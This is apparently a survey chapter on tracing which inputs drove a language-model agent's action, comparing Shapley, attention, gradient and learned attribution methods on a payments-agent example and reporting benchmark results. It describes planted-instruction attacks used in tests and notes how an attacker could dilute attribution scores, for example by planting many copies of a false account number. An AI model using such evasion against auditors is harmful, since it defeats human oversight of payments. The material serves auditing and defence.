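Calculating exact Shapley values requires scoring every subset of the inputs. Three inputs have 8 subsets, ten have 1,024 and forty have about a trillion. *TracLLM* (2025) makes the calculation practical on long contexts by narrowing the context down to the texts that contribute most, and it can use Shapley or leave-one-out scores to do so.

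Shapley values can also be negative. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran an agent with all 32 combinations of five components, and the planning component got −0.029 because adding it tended to reduce accuracy. Similarly, an input such as a warning would get a negative score if it made the payment less likely but didn't prevent it. Sorting the scores from high to low would put the warning below inputs that made no difference, so a company would do better to sort by absolute value.

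*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies Shapley values to an agent's tools. The method runs the agent with all its tools, then with each tool removed in turn, and then with random sets of tools. A set's value is how similar in meaning the agent's response with that set is to its response with all the tools, as measured by an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. The method doesn't need access to the model's probabilities or internals. At the suggested sampling rate, eight tools take about 130 runs instead of 256, but the rate is a fixed fraction of all subsets, so ten tools would take more than 500.

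For the payments agent, AgentSHAP's scores would be too coarse. If the email and the old invoices all came from one mailbox search, removing the search tool would remove them together, so they would share one score. The similarity measure would also rate two payment confirmations as nearly identical if they differed only in the account number.

A Shapley value explains whatever v measures. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) scores an agent's stored rules by running the agent with random subsets of the rules and recording whether it solves the problem. The agent can use these scores to choose which rules to retrieve in future, but they don't show which rules a particular action relied on, since an agent can rely on a rule and still fail.

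### Attention

Attention methods use numbers that the model already computes, so they don't need the repeated runs that removal methods do. Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, has several *attention heads*. When the model processes a token, each head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. The head then multiplies a vector from each of these tokens by the token's weight and adds up the results. The obvious score for an input is the weight its tokens receive while the model produces the action, averaged over all heads.

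That average works well for some models and badly for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show why with a question about the shortest field goal in a football game. One head put most of its weight on the distances of the three field goals, and two others concentrated on apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2, therefore learns a coefficient θ for each head:

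score(i) = Σ θ_h × (attention from the output to input i in head h), summed over all heads.

The coefficients θ are learned from 2,000 examples. Random parts of each example's context are hidden 32 times, and θ is adjusted until the scores predict how this changes the output's probability. This training takes about 64,000 forward passes and is done once per model. Scoring a new output then takes less than half the time of a single forward pass.

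AT2 learns to predict the effect of removing each input, so it also misses the dependencies that removal misses. If deleting the email never changes the payment, a perfectly trained AT2 would give the email a low score.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) addresses two other weaknesses of plain averages. First, attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, while the weights on the rest are mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the K tokens in each text that receive the most attention. Second, when several texts favour the same output, they divide the attention between them. In the extreme case where a head scores m tokens identically, none can receive more than 1/m of its weight, so five copies of a planted instruction get at most a fifth each.

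AttnTrace counters this by drawing random subsets of the texts, scoring each subset with the original output attached, and averaging the scores, so copies of the same instruction appear together less often. Each subset takes one pass, and the method took around 10 seconds per output, compared with more than 100 seconds for *TracLLM*.

Even a well-measured attention weight shows only how much of a token's vector a head takes in, not how much the model uses the token. The vector may be tiny, or a later step may cancel it. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.01 contributes 0.009, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 1 contributes 0.1. Xu and colleagues describe a real program whose prompt has one slot for a query and another for a delimiter, a string that separates parts of the text. The model attends to both, but only the query decides the output. They also prove that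 an input that receives almost no attention can decide the output once its content changes.

Researchers debated whether attention explains a model's predictions well before today's models. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that attention agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out, and that very different attention weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) disputed that these tests settled the question. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) concluded that attention predicts importance noisily and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". Most of this debate concerned small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes. A large language model has hundreds or thousands of heads, so AT2 can learn which ones to rely on. But learned weights still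 don't provide the nearly fail-safe indicator that a company needs if it wants to leave records unchecked.

### Gradients

A model converts each token into a vector of numbers, its *embedding*. The *gradient* of the output with respect to an embedding describes how fast the output would change if those numbers moved slightly. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, set out two common scores. If q(y) is the model's output for token y and g_i is its gradient with respect to the embedding x_i of token i, then

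- gradient norm: the sum of the absolute values in g_i;
- gradient × input: the dot product g_i · x_i, which can be positive or negative.

Both methods need one forward pass and one backward pass, which works back from the output through the whole network. A backward pass takes several times as long as a forward pass and uses far more memory.

Scores for a single output token mix everything that made the token likely, including grammar. Yin and Neubig instead explain why the model predicted y rather than an alternative f, by taking the gradient of q(y) − q(f). When the model continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", their method attributed the choice of "barking" over "crying" to the word "dog", and the choice of "barking" over "walking" to "stop".

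In the payments case, one could look for control influence, such as that of the payment policy, by contrasting the name of the payment tool with the name of the tool for asking a manager. To look for content flow, one could instead contrast the digits 4471 with another account's digits.

The contrast, log p(y) − log p(f), also avoids a problem with ordinary gradients of log-probability. Those gradients contain the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the chosen token. At p = 0.98 the factor is 0.02, so nearly every input looks unimportant. Xu and colleagues found that for one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, an open model, all the alternatives together had less than 1% of the probability. The normalising term cancels in the contrast, so the factor disappears.

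Either way, a gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the numbers that represent the existing text. Adding the dispute stamp to the June invoice is a larger change, so the gradient computed on the unstamped invoice may not predict its effect.

### Scores for an agent's history

The methods so far mostly treat the context as a set of texts, but an agent receives its inputs in sequence. Qian and colleagues replay the history one component at a time, where a component is a single observation or a single step by the agent. After each one, they compute the log-probability of the action that the agent finally took. The *temporal gain* of component i is

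g_i = log p(action | history to i) − log p(action | history to i − 1).

They then score the sentences inside the components with the largest gains, using two quantities:

- drop(s) = log p(action | history to i) − log p(action | the same history without s);
- hold(s) = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | history to i).

A sentence's score is the sum of the two. The full-history term cancels out of that sum, so the score compares how probable the action is given the sentence alone with how probable it is given everything else up to that point.

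In one test, a financial adviser agent recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be extremely frugal. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid off, and the top sentence was the one about the laptop helping the user earn $800. The agent had apparently generalised from one good purchase.

The gain depends on the order in which the inputs arrived. With the probabilities above, if the email arrives after the delivery note and before the vendor record, it raises the probability of the payment from 0.0001 to 0.92, a gain of 9.1. If it arrives after the vendor record, its gain is 0, because a second copy of a fact gets no credit. The email, the final context and the action are the same in both cases. Temporal gain is in effect the row of the Shapley table for the order that occurred, in log form.

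This affects the sentence scores too, because they cover only components with large gains and use only the history up to that component. If the email arrived second, the method would not score its sentences. The agent's own reasoning is also a component. If the agent writes "The documents match, so I will pay account 4471" before it acts, that sentence may get much of the gain, and somebody still has to trace it back to a record. AT2 could help with that step, because it can score the parts of a model's reasoning in the same way as its inputs. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) instead has a language model pick out the source of one stated aspect of an action.

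For the ten payment inputs, the costs and access requirements compare as follows:

| Method | Cost for ten inputs | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 passes | Probability of a given output |
| ContextCite | 32 or more passes | Probability of a given output |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 passes | Probability of a given output |
| AgentSHAP (ten tools) | Over 500 full agent runs | Responses only |
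| AT2 | Under one pass, after training | Attention weights |
| AttnTrace | One pass per random subset | Attention weights |
| Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | All the model's weights |
| Temporal gain | One pass per input and per agent step | Probability of a given output |

Commercial services keep their models' weights private, so Wang, Geng and colleagues suggest giving the text and the closed model's output to an open model. The scores then describe how the open model would use the inputs, but the closed model may rely on different ones.

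### Measuring faithfulness, and which measures reveal a miss

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019) distinguishes explanations that people find *plausible* from *faithful* explanations, which identify what the model relied on. Researchers mostly test faithfulness by removing inputs, using one of four measures.

The *top-k drop* is the fall in the action's log-probability after deleting the k highest-scoring inputs. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in plain probability after deleting everything the method selected. High values show that the selected inputs mattered, but provide little information about the inputs the method left out. In the payments example, the best possible top-1 drop is 1.95, from deleting the delivery note. A method that selected only the delivery note would achieve that score while leaving the account number unchecked. Leave-one-out always gets the best top-1 score because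 it scores each input by the same drop that the measure calculates.

*Sufficiency* is the fall in probability when only the selected inputs remain, so here a low value is good, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains. This measure does catch the missing account number. With only the delivery note left, the probability falls from 0.98 to about zero, which shows the company that it left out something the payment needs. Adding the vendor record brings the probability back to 0.98 and the measure to 0, with the email still excluded. Yet an extra sentence in that email could still make the agent less likely to pay, and sufficiency can't reveal this because it tests only the sufficiency claim.

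The *linear datamodelling score* tests a method's scores for all the inputs, including the low ones. It takes random subsets of the context, adds up the scores of the inputs in each, and computes the rank correlation between those sums and the true probabilities of the action. Over the eight subsets in the example, the Shapley values get 0.80. The leave-one-out scores get 0.75, although they give the email zero and the vendor record close to zero. The measure averages over many subsets, so a serious miss can lower a method's result only slightly.

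Some tests use labels instead. Wang, Geng and colleagues plant malicious texts and report *recall*, the share of those texts that the method ranks among its top five. One minus recall gives the miss rate for planted texts only, since the labels don't cover ordinary records that the output also depended on. Qian and colleagues asked five people to mark the responsible sentences in eight agent runs and kept the sentences that all five had marked. Their measure, Hit@k, counts a success if at least one of those sentences is among the top k, so a method can score perfectly even if it misses all the other marked sentences.

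All of these measures either leave the excluded inputs unchanged or delete them. Finding a miss under the invariance claim requires changing the content of an excluded input, for instance by putting the dispute stamp on the June invoice, and checking whether the agent still pays.

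## What the scores cannot prove

A company that leaves low-scoring inputs unchecked is assuming that a low score shows the input didn't matter. Several theorems that bear on this assumption cover changes of different sizes. A *local* result, like a gradient, covers only very small shifts in the numbers representing an input, while a result about *finite* changes covers replacing one text with another. Even changing one digit in a document is a finite change, because any edit swaps whole tokens. The company's assumption is about finite changes, but most of the positive theorems are local.

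### Flow as mutual information

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure how much a model's output reveals about a small disturbance of one input. GIF stands for geometric information flow, which they define like this:

1. Add random noise U to the embeddings of the input's tokens. Each coordinate of U has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ, and the rest of the context stays the same.
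2. Let the model draw its next token Y from the resulting probabilities.
3. The flow is the *mutual information* I(U; Y), the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about U. It is zero exactly when Y is independent of the noise.

Computing this exactly would mean averaging the model's output over all possible noise, so they prove an upper bound. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's final internal vector with respect to the input's embeddings. Let W be the matrix that turns that vector into *logits*, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities p. The *Fisher information* F = diag(p) − ppᵀ measures how much a small shift in the logits changes those probabilities. With M = JᵀWᵀFWJ and Id the identity matrix, the theorem is

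I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(Id + τM) + o(τ),

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ.

The proof starts from the fact that mutual information equals the average divergence between the output under a particular noise value and the average output under noise. Replacing the average output with the noise-free output can only increase this average divergence. For small noise u, the new divergence is close to ½uᵀMu, which averages to τ/2 times the sum of M's diagonal entries. The log-determinant differs from this value by a term of order τ².

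For example, suppose a single number u represents the input and the model chooses between two tokens, "pay" with logit βu and "stop" with logit 0. Then M = β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "pay". With β = 2 and u = 0, p is 0.5 and M is 1, so at τ = 0.01 the bound is ½ ln 1.01 nats, or about 0.007 bits.

Štorek and colleagues call their measure *locally sound*, which means that it does not undercount the flow as τ approaches zero. They say they do not examine how the model behaves under arbitrary changes to the prompt. A score of exactly zero means only that the flow vanishes faster than τ. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, but note that this does not verify any deployed model. They estimate the score from random probes, which adds a chance of error. By their formula, 82 probes are enough for a 99% chance that the estimate is within 50% of the true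 value.

The measure is good at finding text that caused harm. On three security benchmarks, Štorek and colleagues ranked the tokens each agent had read and counted how many of the top-ranked ones came from planted instructions or private data. When they compared a random run that broke the policy with a random run that didn't, the violating run had the higher count about 80% of the time using the top 5 tokens and 91% using the top 50. GPT-5.5, asked to pick out the influential tokens itself, reached 73% and 87% at about nine times the cost.

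Those results concern high scores, but one of Štorek and colleagues' examples concerns a low one. An agent turned a user's private notes into a public comment that included a neighbour's name but left out a home address. GIF gave the address zero flow, while an attention score gave it 9%. They describe GIF's result as certifying zero flow, which is reasonable if the question is whether the comment leaked the address. But a local theorem can't establish the invariance claim needed to leave a record unchecked, because that claim would also have to hold if the address line had contained a request not to post the notes.

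### What attention can rule out

Xu and colleagues prove a related local result about the paths that information can take, and they checked all their theorems in Lean. In an ordinary transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information from one token position to another. If a head at position t gives weight a to an earlier position s, a small change in the vector at s changes the head's output at t by at most a × c times the size of that change, where c depends on the head's matrices and the vectors involved. With a = 0.001 and c = 50, the output changes by at most 0.05 times as much as the vector at s.

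The proof works because position s can affect the head in only two ways. It supplies a vector that the head multiplies by the attention weight a, and it helps set a. The derivative of a softmax weight contains the weight as a factor, so both effects shrink as a shrinks. Combining these bounds over all layers gives a bound for the whole model. If no chain of attention leads from an input to the output, small changes to that input have no first-order effect.

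This rarely helps in practice, because softmax gives every available token some weight. Exact zeros occur only where the design blocks attention, as in layers limited to a fixed number of recent tokens. An input's influence can also pass through other positions. On Qwen3-8B, the direct route from input to output carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input, so a score based only on direct attention misses part of the influence.

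Hybrid models also contain *state-space layers*, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each token. An input can make that summary fade faster, and the attention bound doesn't cover this effect. If an old invoice multiplies the summary of everything before it by e⁻² ≈ 0.14, a delivery note the agent read earlier loses most of its effect in that layer, even if no later token attends to the invoice.

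Attention can also rank two inputs in the wrong order in every head. Suppose one head gives weight 0.6 to an old invoice and 0.4 to the delivery note. A second head gives all its weight to the invoice and applies −0.6 times the first head's transformation. The invoice's contributions cancel (0.6 − 0.6 = 0), while the delivery note still contributes 0.4. Any score that rises with attention will rank the invoice at least as high as the note, so no threshold on that score can keep the note and exclude the invoice. The weights here depend only on position, so the result holds for changes of any size to the inputs' contents, not only infinitesimal ones.

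### Low scores for decisive inputs

The vanishing-attention proposition of Xu and colleagues applies directly to the dispute stamp. Let u = −1 if the June invoice has no stamp and u = 1 if it has one. An attention head divides its attention between the invoice, with logit βu, and a neutral token, with logit 0, so the weight on the invoice is 1/(1 + e^(−βu)). Copying from the invoice favours "stop", and copying from the neutral token favours "pay".

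With β = 20, the unstamped invoice gets a weight of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ and the model pays, whereas the stamped invoice gets nearly all the weight and the model stops. This is consistent with the routing bound, which covers only small changes from u = −1. Xu and colleagues compare this case to Denning's implicit flow through a branch the program did not take.

The proposition shows only that such heads are possible, and trained models may not contain them. Xu and colleagues examined 11,746 inputs that reached the output of Qwen3-8B, and each received at least 1% of the attention in 11 or more of the model's 1,152 heads. That is reassuring about inputs whose actual content the model used, but the unstamped invoice is not one of them, since its content made no difference. We therefore can't infer from this result how much attention a model gives to the place where a stamp would have been.

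Gradients can also be small for a decisive input, because their factor of 1 − p is close to zero when the chosen token's probability p is close to 1. For a chosen token y, the derivative of log p(y) with respect to the logits is a vector with 1 − p(y) in y's entry and minus the other tokens' probabilities in theirs. Its length is at most √2(1 − p(y)), so the gradient with respect to the input is at most √2(1 − p(y)) times the sensitivity of the logits to the input. The Fisher information behind GIF also shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the most likely token.

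The two-token model shows how misleading this can be, because both scores are close to zero for the delivery note even though it decides the payment. Let u = 1 if the note records the full delivery of 1,200 cartons and u = −1 if it records 900, and set β = 20. When u = 1, the model pays with a probability within about two billionths of 1, the gradient is 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, and the Fisher score M is 8.2 × 10⁻⁷. If the note records 900 cartons instead, the model stops.

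The same case shows why the error term in the GIF theorem matters. At τ = 0.01, the log-determinant is 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the actual mutual information is about 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ nats, about seven times as large. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees accuracy only as τ approaches zero.

The contrastive gradients of Yin and Neubig lack the factor of 1 − p. The contrast between "pay" and "stop" has a gradient of 20 here, so this method would flag the delivery note. But it would not flag the unstamped invoice in the attention example, because u affects the logits there only through the attention weight, whose derivative is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁸.

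Deleting an input is a finite change, so it avoids the weaknesses of derivatives, but it has its own limit on confident outputs. Xu and colleagues show that if the action's probability is at least m both with and without the input, deleting the input changes the log-probability by at most (1 − m)/m, which is about 0.02 for m = 0.98.

### Copies and overdetermination

Leave-one-out gave low scores to both the vendor record and the email because each contains the account number. Xu and colleagues state a general proposition about such cases. If there are two or more interchangeable copies, and the output depends only on whether at least one remains, deleting any single copy has exactly zero effect. Only deleting every copy can change the output. This result is exact and concerns finite changes.

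If the Marlow invoice had also included the account number, there would be three copies of it. Assuming the copies are interchangeable, deleting one or two would leave the payment just as likely, while deleting all three would make it nearly impossible. A search for such a group among forty inputs would have to try 40 single deletions, 780 pairs and 9,880 triples.

Theorists of causation call this *overdetermination*. Lawyers often use the *but-for* test, which says that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match alone would burn it down. The forest would have burned without the first match, and also without the second, so by the but-for test neither match caused the fire.

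Halpern and Pearl's definition lets other facts change before testing whether the outcome depends on a suspected cause. If the second match is removed, whether the forest burns depends on the first. To prevent abuse, the definition also requires that these changes not alter the outcome while the suspected cause stays in place. In the payments case, deleting the email makes the vendor record decisive. ContextCite's random subsets and the Shapley orderings work for the same reason.

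Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows other facts to be held fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, the two matches together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". This answer is more useful to a company choosing what to check because it identifies the group of documents that supplied the account number.

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, instead gives each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(1 + n), where n is the smallest number of other changes that would make it decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of an election. Each voter for the winner has responsibility 1/6 if the result is 11–0, and 1 if it is 6–5. Similarly, if any one of k copies of an input would be enough, each has responsibility 1/k. Each copy's Shapley value is also 1/k of the total, because only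 the first copy added makes a difference. A fraudster who planted eleven copies of a false account number would therefore reduce each copy's score to about 0.09, below a threshold of 0.1.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) pairs overdetermination with *preemption*, in which one cause acts and prevents a backup from operating. For example, the agent might take the account number from the vendor record but use the email if the record were deleted, so deleting the record would appear to have no effect. Halpern's definition handles this by holding an intermediate fact fixed, here that the agent did not take the number from the email. A tester can do that if the agent looks up the number in a separate, logged step. If the choice happens inside a single forward pass, the tester would have to change the network's internal values. Mueller (2024), in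 *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that researchers who change those values one component at a time also miss redundant causes.

Mueller also points out that an action can depend on a step, and that step on an input, without the action depending on the input. Suppose an email announces a new account, which prompts the agent to look up the vendor record, and the agent then pays the old account. The payment depends on the lookup, and the lookup depends on the email, but the agent would have paid the old account even without the email. Tracing an action back one step at a time can therefore add needless checks.

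### Where a guarantee can come from

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader result about SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline and the actual input. Both methods are *complete*, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. They are also *linear*, so if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would have by itself. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule that uses only these scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

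A feature can score zero even when a small change to it would change the model's output. Suppose a model has one feature, u, with an actual value of 1 and a baseline of 0. The functions f(u) = 0 and g(u) = 10u(1 − u) both equal 0 at those two points, so completeness gives the feature a score of zero in each. But moving u from 1 to 1.1 leaves f at 0 and takes g to −1.1. The general proof changes a model far from the actual input, which changes the score without affecting the model's behaviour near that input. Bilodeau and colleagues quote medical researchers who interpreted Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules for clinical trials had no effect on the survival results.

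This theorem doesn't cover leave-one-out and attention scores, because they are not complete, but a simpler argument does. Two agents' networks could compute the same values on the ten payment records, on every version with some records blanked out, and on anything very close to those. One network could have an extra unit that switches on only when the June invoice carries a dispute stamp and makes the agent stop, while the other agent pays regardless. Every removal, attention and gradient score computed on those records would be the same for both agents, so no threshold could exclude the invoice for one and keep it for the other.

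Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on changed inputs. If a record can hold only a few values, the company can try every combination of its values and those of the other excluded records. It cannot do this for free text, but it could build the system so that the invoice never enters the conversation that determines the payment. Both agents would then pay whether or not the stamp is present.

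The company can instead set the threshold statistically, by collecting cases in which people have labelled the inputs that mattered and choosing a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a chosen level on similar cases. Xu and colleagues prove that this calibration works for any score, because it relies on measured errors and does not assume that low scores are safe. The guarantee applies to the average over cases, not to each payment, and only to the kind of miss that the labels record. If the labels record whether an input's actual content reached the output, the unstamped invoice counts as irrelevant, so excluding it never counts as a miss.

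## Experiments on single model calls

Whatever threshold a company sets, a tracing method reduces the number of inputs to check only if its scores separate the inputs a model used from the ones it didn't. Researchers have mostly measured this separation on single calls, in which a model reads a prompt and answers once.

### ContextCite's tests

In 2024 Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article (TyDi QA), questions whose answers draw on several short documents (HotpotQA), and news articles to summarise (CNN DailyMail). Two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, wrote the answers. Each sentence of the context counted as one input, so a Wikipedia article had 166 inputs on average, a HotpotQA question 42 and a news story 32. ContextCite then scored the inputs for every sentence of every answer, using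 32, 64, 128 or 256 random ablations.

With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and semantic similarity on both the top-k drop and the linear datamodelling score. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also performed better in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B.

Such a small number of ablations can be enough because a statement usually relies on few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant if deleting it alone changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Typically only a handful of sentences were relevant, both in the news stories and in Wikipedia articles of about 100 sentences paired with search queries. That is encouraging for selective checking, but the test undercounts because it misses facts that appear twice. It also wouldn't count an email that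 lowers the probability of a payment from 0.98 to 0.60, a factor of only 1.6.

The ContextCite paper also planted instructions in the context and checked whether the method ranked them first. It did in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did in 90% and 85% of attacks, in two sets of about twenty each. In one failure, the planted sentence told the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player, and the method ranked that sentence in the top three but not first. The model changed only that detail of an otherwise normal answer, much as a fraudster might change only the account number on a payment.

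### Why the measure matters

The top-k drop and the datamodelling score both favour ContextCite, because they measure how well a method predicts the effects of deletion and ContextCite fits its weights to predict them. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) raise this objection in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, after rerunning four methods on Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models. ContextCite had the best datamodelling score in all nine combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 0.77 to 0.97, while TracLLM scored 0.64 to 0.82. On a set of cybersecurity questions, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller instead measured how well the model answered with only the top-ranked passages, and how much worse it did without them. TracLLM came first on this measure in seven of nine comparisons.

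AT2's results also vary between evaluations. AT2 learns to predict the effects of deletion, and when Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged it by those effects, it did about as well as fitting a separate model to many ablations of each example. It did much worse in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, who used labels that don't come from deletion. Their comparison is the largest of these, and they propose their own method, Sightline.

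### How Sightline scores an input

Sightline takes a recorded prompt and output and runs the model over both in one forward pass. For each input and each attention head, it computes three numbers:

- the *average* attention that the input receives from the positions where the model predicts an output token;
- the *peak* attention it receives from any one of those positions;
- its *share*, which is the average divided by the attention the head gives to the whole prompt, leaving out the first token because it absorbs attention in many heads regardless of content.

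Sightline takes the logarithm of each number, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.01 to 0.1. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, which gives 3 × 36 × 32 = 3,456 numbers per input. Call this list φ. A logistic regression, fitted once on labelled examples, turns it into a score

z = w·φ + b,

and Sightline reports the input as used if z is at least a threshold τ. Some of the weights in w can be negative, so attention from certain heads counts against an input. This is how Sightline can set aside text that a model attends to but doesn't use. In the program with a query and a delimiter, the query scored +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7.

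When Xu and colleagues averaged the heads within each layer instead of keeping them separate, accuracy fell by 6.6 to 13.7 points.

### Prompts, values and labels

The prompts come from open-source programs that call a language model. Each prompt is a template with slots that the program fills with values, such as a user's question or a retrieved document. Each filled slot is one input. Xu and colleagues fitted every trained method on an older batch of 8,105 inputs. They tested on a new batch of 4,918 inputs per model. The new batch came from 2,103 repository families (a repository together with its copies), none of which appeared in the older batch. Of the new calls long enough to compare, 1.7% had near-duplicate templates.

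The researchers could not record the values that real users had supplied, because running thousands of programs would have required each program's keys, services and users. Instead, they had a language model propose a plausible value for each slot based on the surrounding code. Three of the researchers judged 95 of 100 proposed values plausible. When other models proposed new values for 100 slots, the label stayed the same for 96–98% of them.

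Four open models answered the prompts: Qwen3-8B, Granite 4.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, a hybrid with only four attention layers. For each answer, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 independently labelled whether each input reached the output. They then saw one another's reasons for up to three rounds, and the majority label became the reference. Their agreement before discussion was 0.76 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 of the inputs, and agreement among all five raters on those inputs was 0.74.

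### Accuracy

Most inputs in these programs reach the output, so a method that reports all of them would be correct about 87% of the time but wouldn't reduce the checking needed. Xu and colleagues therefore use Macro-F1, which averages the F1 for used inputs and the F1 for unused ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported items that are correct) and recall (the share of true items reported). Reporting everything gives an F1 of about 93 for used inputs and 0 for unused ones, so its Macro-F1 is about 47.

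The comparison includes two methods not yet described. *Replacement* has a language model write an alternative value for an input, then measures how much the original output's log-probability changes. RTBAS, a defence for agents, uses attention weighted by gradients. The last two rows of the table are controls. One is a classifier trained on each model's internal vectors. For the other, Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether the output used the input, whichever of the four models had produced it.

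| Method | Gemma | Granite | Qwen | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 86.7 | 84.1 | 86.0 | 81.1 |
| Replacement | 80.5 | 79.6 | 80.2 | 78.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 78.8 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 75.2 |
| ContextCite | 78.1 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 79.1 |
| RTBAS | 72.9 | 73.3 | 72.9 | 74.1 |
| AT2 | 75.9 | 71.3 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| AttnTrace | 66.2 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 70.3 |
| GIF (32 output tokens) | 62.6 | 65.6 | 59.6 | 67.8 |
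| GIF (next token) | 47.0 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 61.3 |
| Classifier on internal vectors | 72.0 | 72.1 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| Asking Qwen3-8B | 51.3 | 49.5 | 49.8 | 49.7 |

Sightline's lead is statistically significant in every comparison except those with Replacement and ContextCite on Nemotron. Asking Qwen3-8B was close to useless, because it answered yes for nearly 99% of inputs.

Part of Sightline's lead comes from its training. It learned from labels of the same kind as the test labels, while several rival methods used such labels only to set a threshold. When Xu and colleagues gave every rival the same training labels, plus simple facts such as the length of each input, the rivals still trailed by 3.2 to 23.8 points. Refitting AT2 to the labels raised its score to between 75.8 and 81.0.

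Two methods can both have a Macro-F1 of 86 yet lead a company to leave different numbers of used inputs unchecked. If 870 of 1,000 inputs were used, a method that misses 30 of them and needlessly reports 34 of the 130 unused inputs scores 86. Nearly a quarter of the 126 inputs it excludes were used. A method that misses 10 and needlessly reports 45 also scores 86, but only about a tenth of the inputs it excludes were used. To control misses, a company would have to calibrate the threshold, as Xu and colleagues also did.

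### Planted values and confident outputs

To test without relying on labels, Xu and colleagues put a unique name, word, number or web address into one input of each of 150 prompts per model. If that value appears word for word in the output, the output must have used the input. This happened 476 times across the four models, and Sightline reported the input every time. If its true miss rate were 3% in the smallest group, it would have had less than a 5% chance of catching all 100 cases there (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so the rate is probably lower. AttnTrace found 34–76% of the planted values, depending on the model, and RTBAS found 42–77%.

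These cases are the easiest kind of content flow to trace, though. A plain text search would also have found all 476, since Xu and colleagues selected them by looking for exact copies. The result therefore provides no evidence about control influence, such as the effect of the $10,000 limit in the payment policy.

Confident outputs are a harder test. They are also more relevant to payments, because an agent that has matched an invoice to an order will usually be nearly certain of its next step. Xu and colleagues sorted the outputs into fifths by the model's confidence and measured AUROC in the most confident fifth. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen used input scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, and guessing gives 50%.

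| Method | AUROC on the most confident fifth (%), range over four models |
|---|---|
| Sightline | 90.9–96.0 |
| ContextCite | 89.4–90.2 |
| Replacement | 87.3–90.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 84.2–88.9 |
| GIF (32 output tokens) | 62.5–75.3 |

GIF does badly here, as expected from the factor of 1 − p in its score. The removal methods do much better, and the difference between ContextCite and Sightline is not significant on Gemma and Nemotron. Sightline's advantage is much larger on duplicated content, which Xu and colleagues tested separately.

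### Cost and closed models

Sightline took a median of 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call on one graphics processor. The removal methods, Replacement and RTBAS took 1.5 to 2.8 times as long, and GIF took 7 to 14 times as long. If the system records the attention while the model writes its answer, Sightline adds about 2% to the running time.

A language model that labels inputs by reading the prompt and output is much slower and more expensive, at about 13 seconds and $0.041 per input. Three such labellers would still cost only about $1.23 for all ten payment inputs, compared with $60 for a clerk to check them at $6 each. For large payments, a company could therefore use the labelling procedure directly instead of a method that imitates it.

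Like AttnTrace, Sightline needs an open model to read a call in place of the model that made it when that model is closed. Xu and colleagues tested this by treating each of their four models as closed and having each of the other three read its recorded calls. Across the twelve pairings, Macro-F1 ranged from 4.2 points lower to 3.2 points higher than when the model read its own calls, and was 0.4 points lower on average. With Qwen3-8B as the reader, the scores were 83.2 to 85.3, about 15 points higher than those from looking for shared text.

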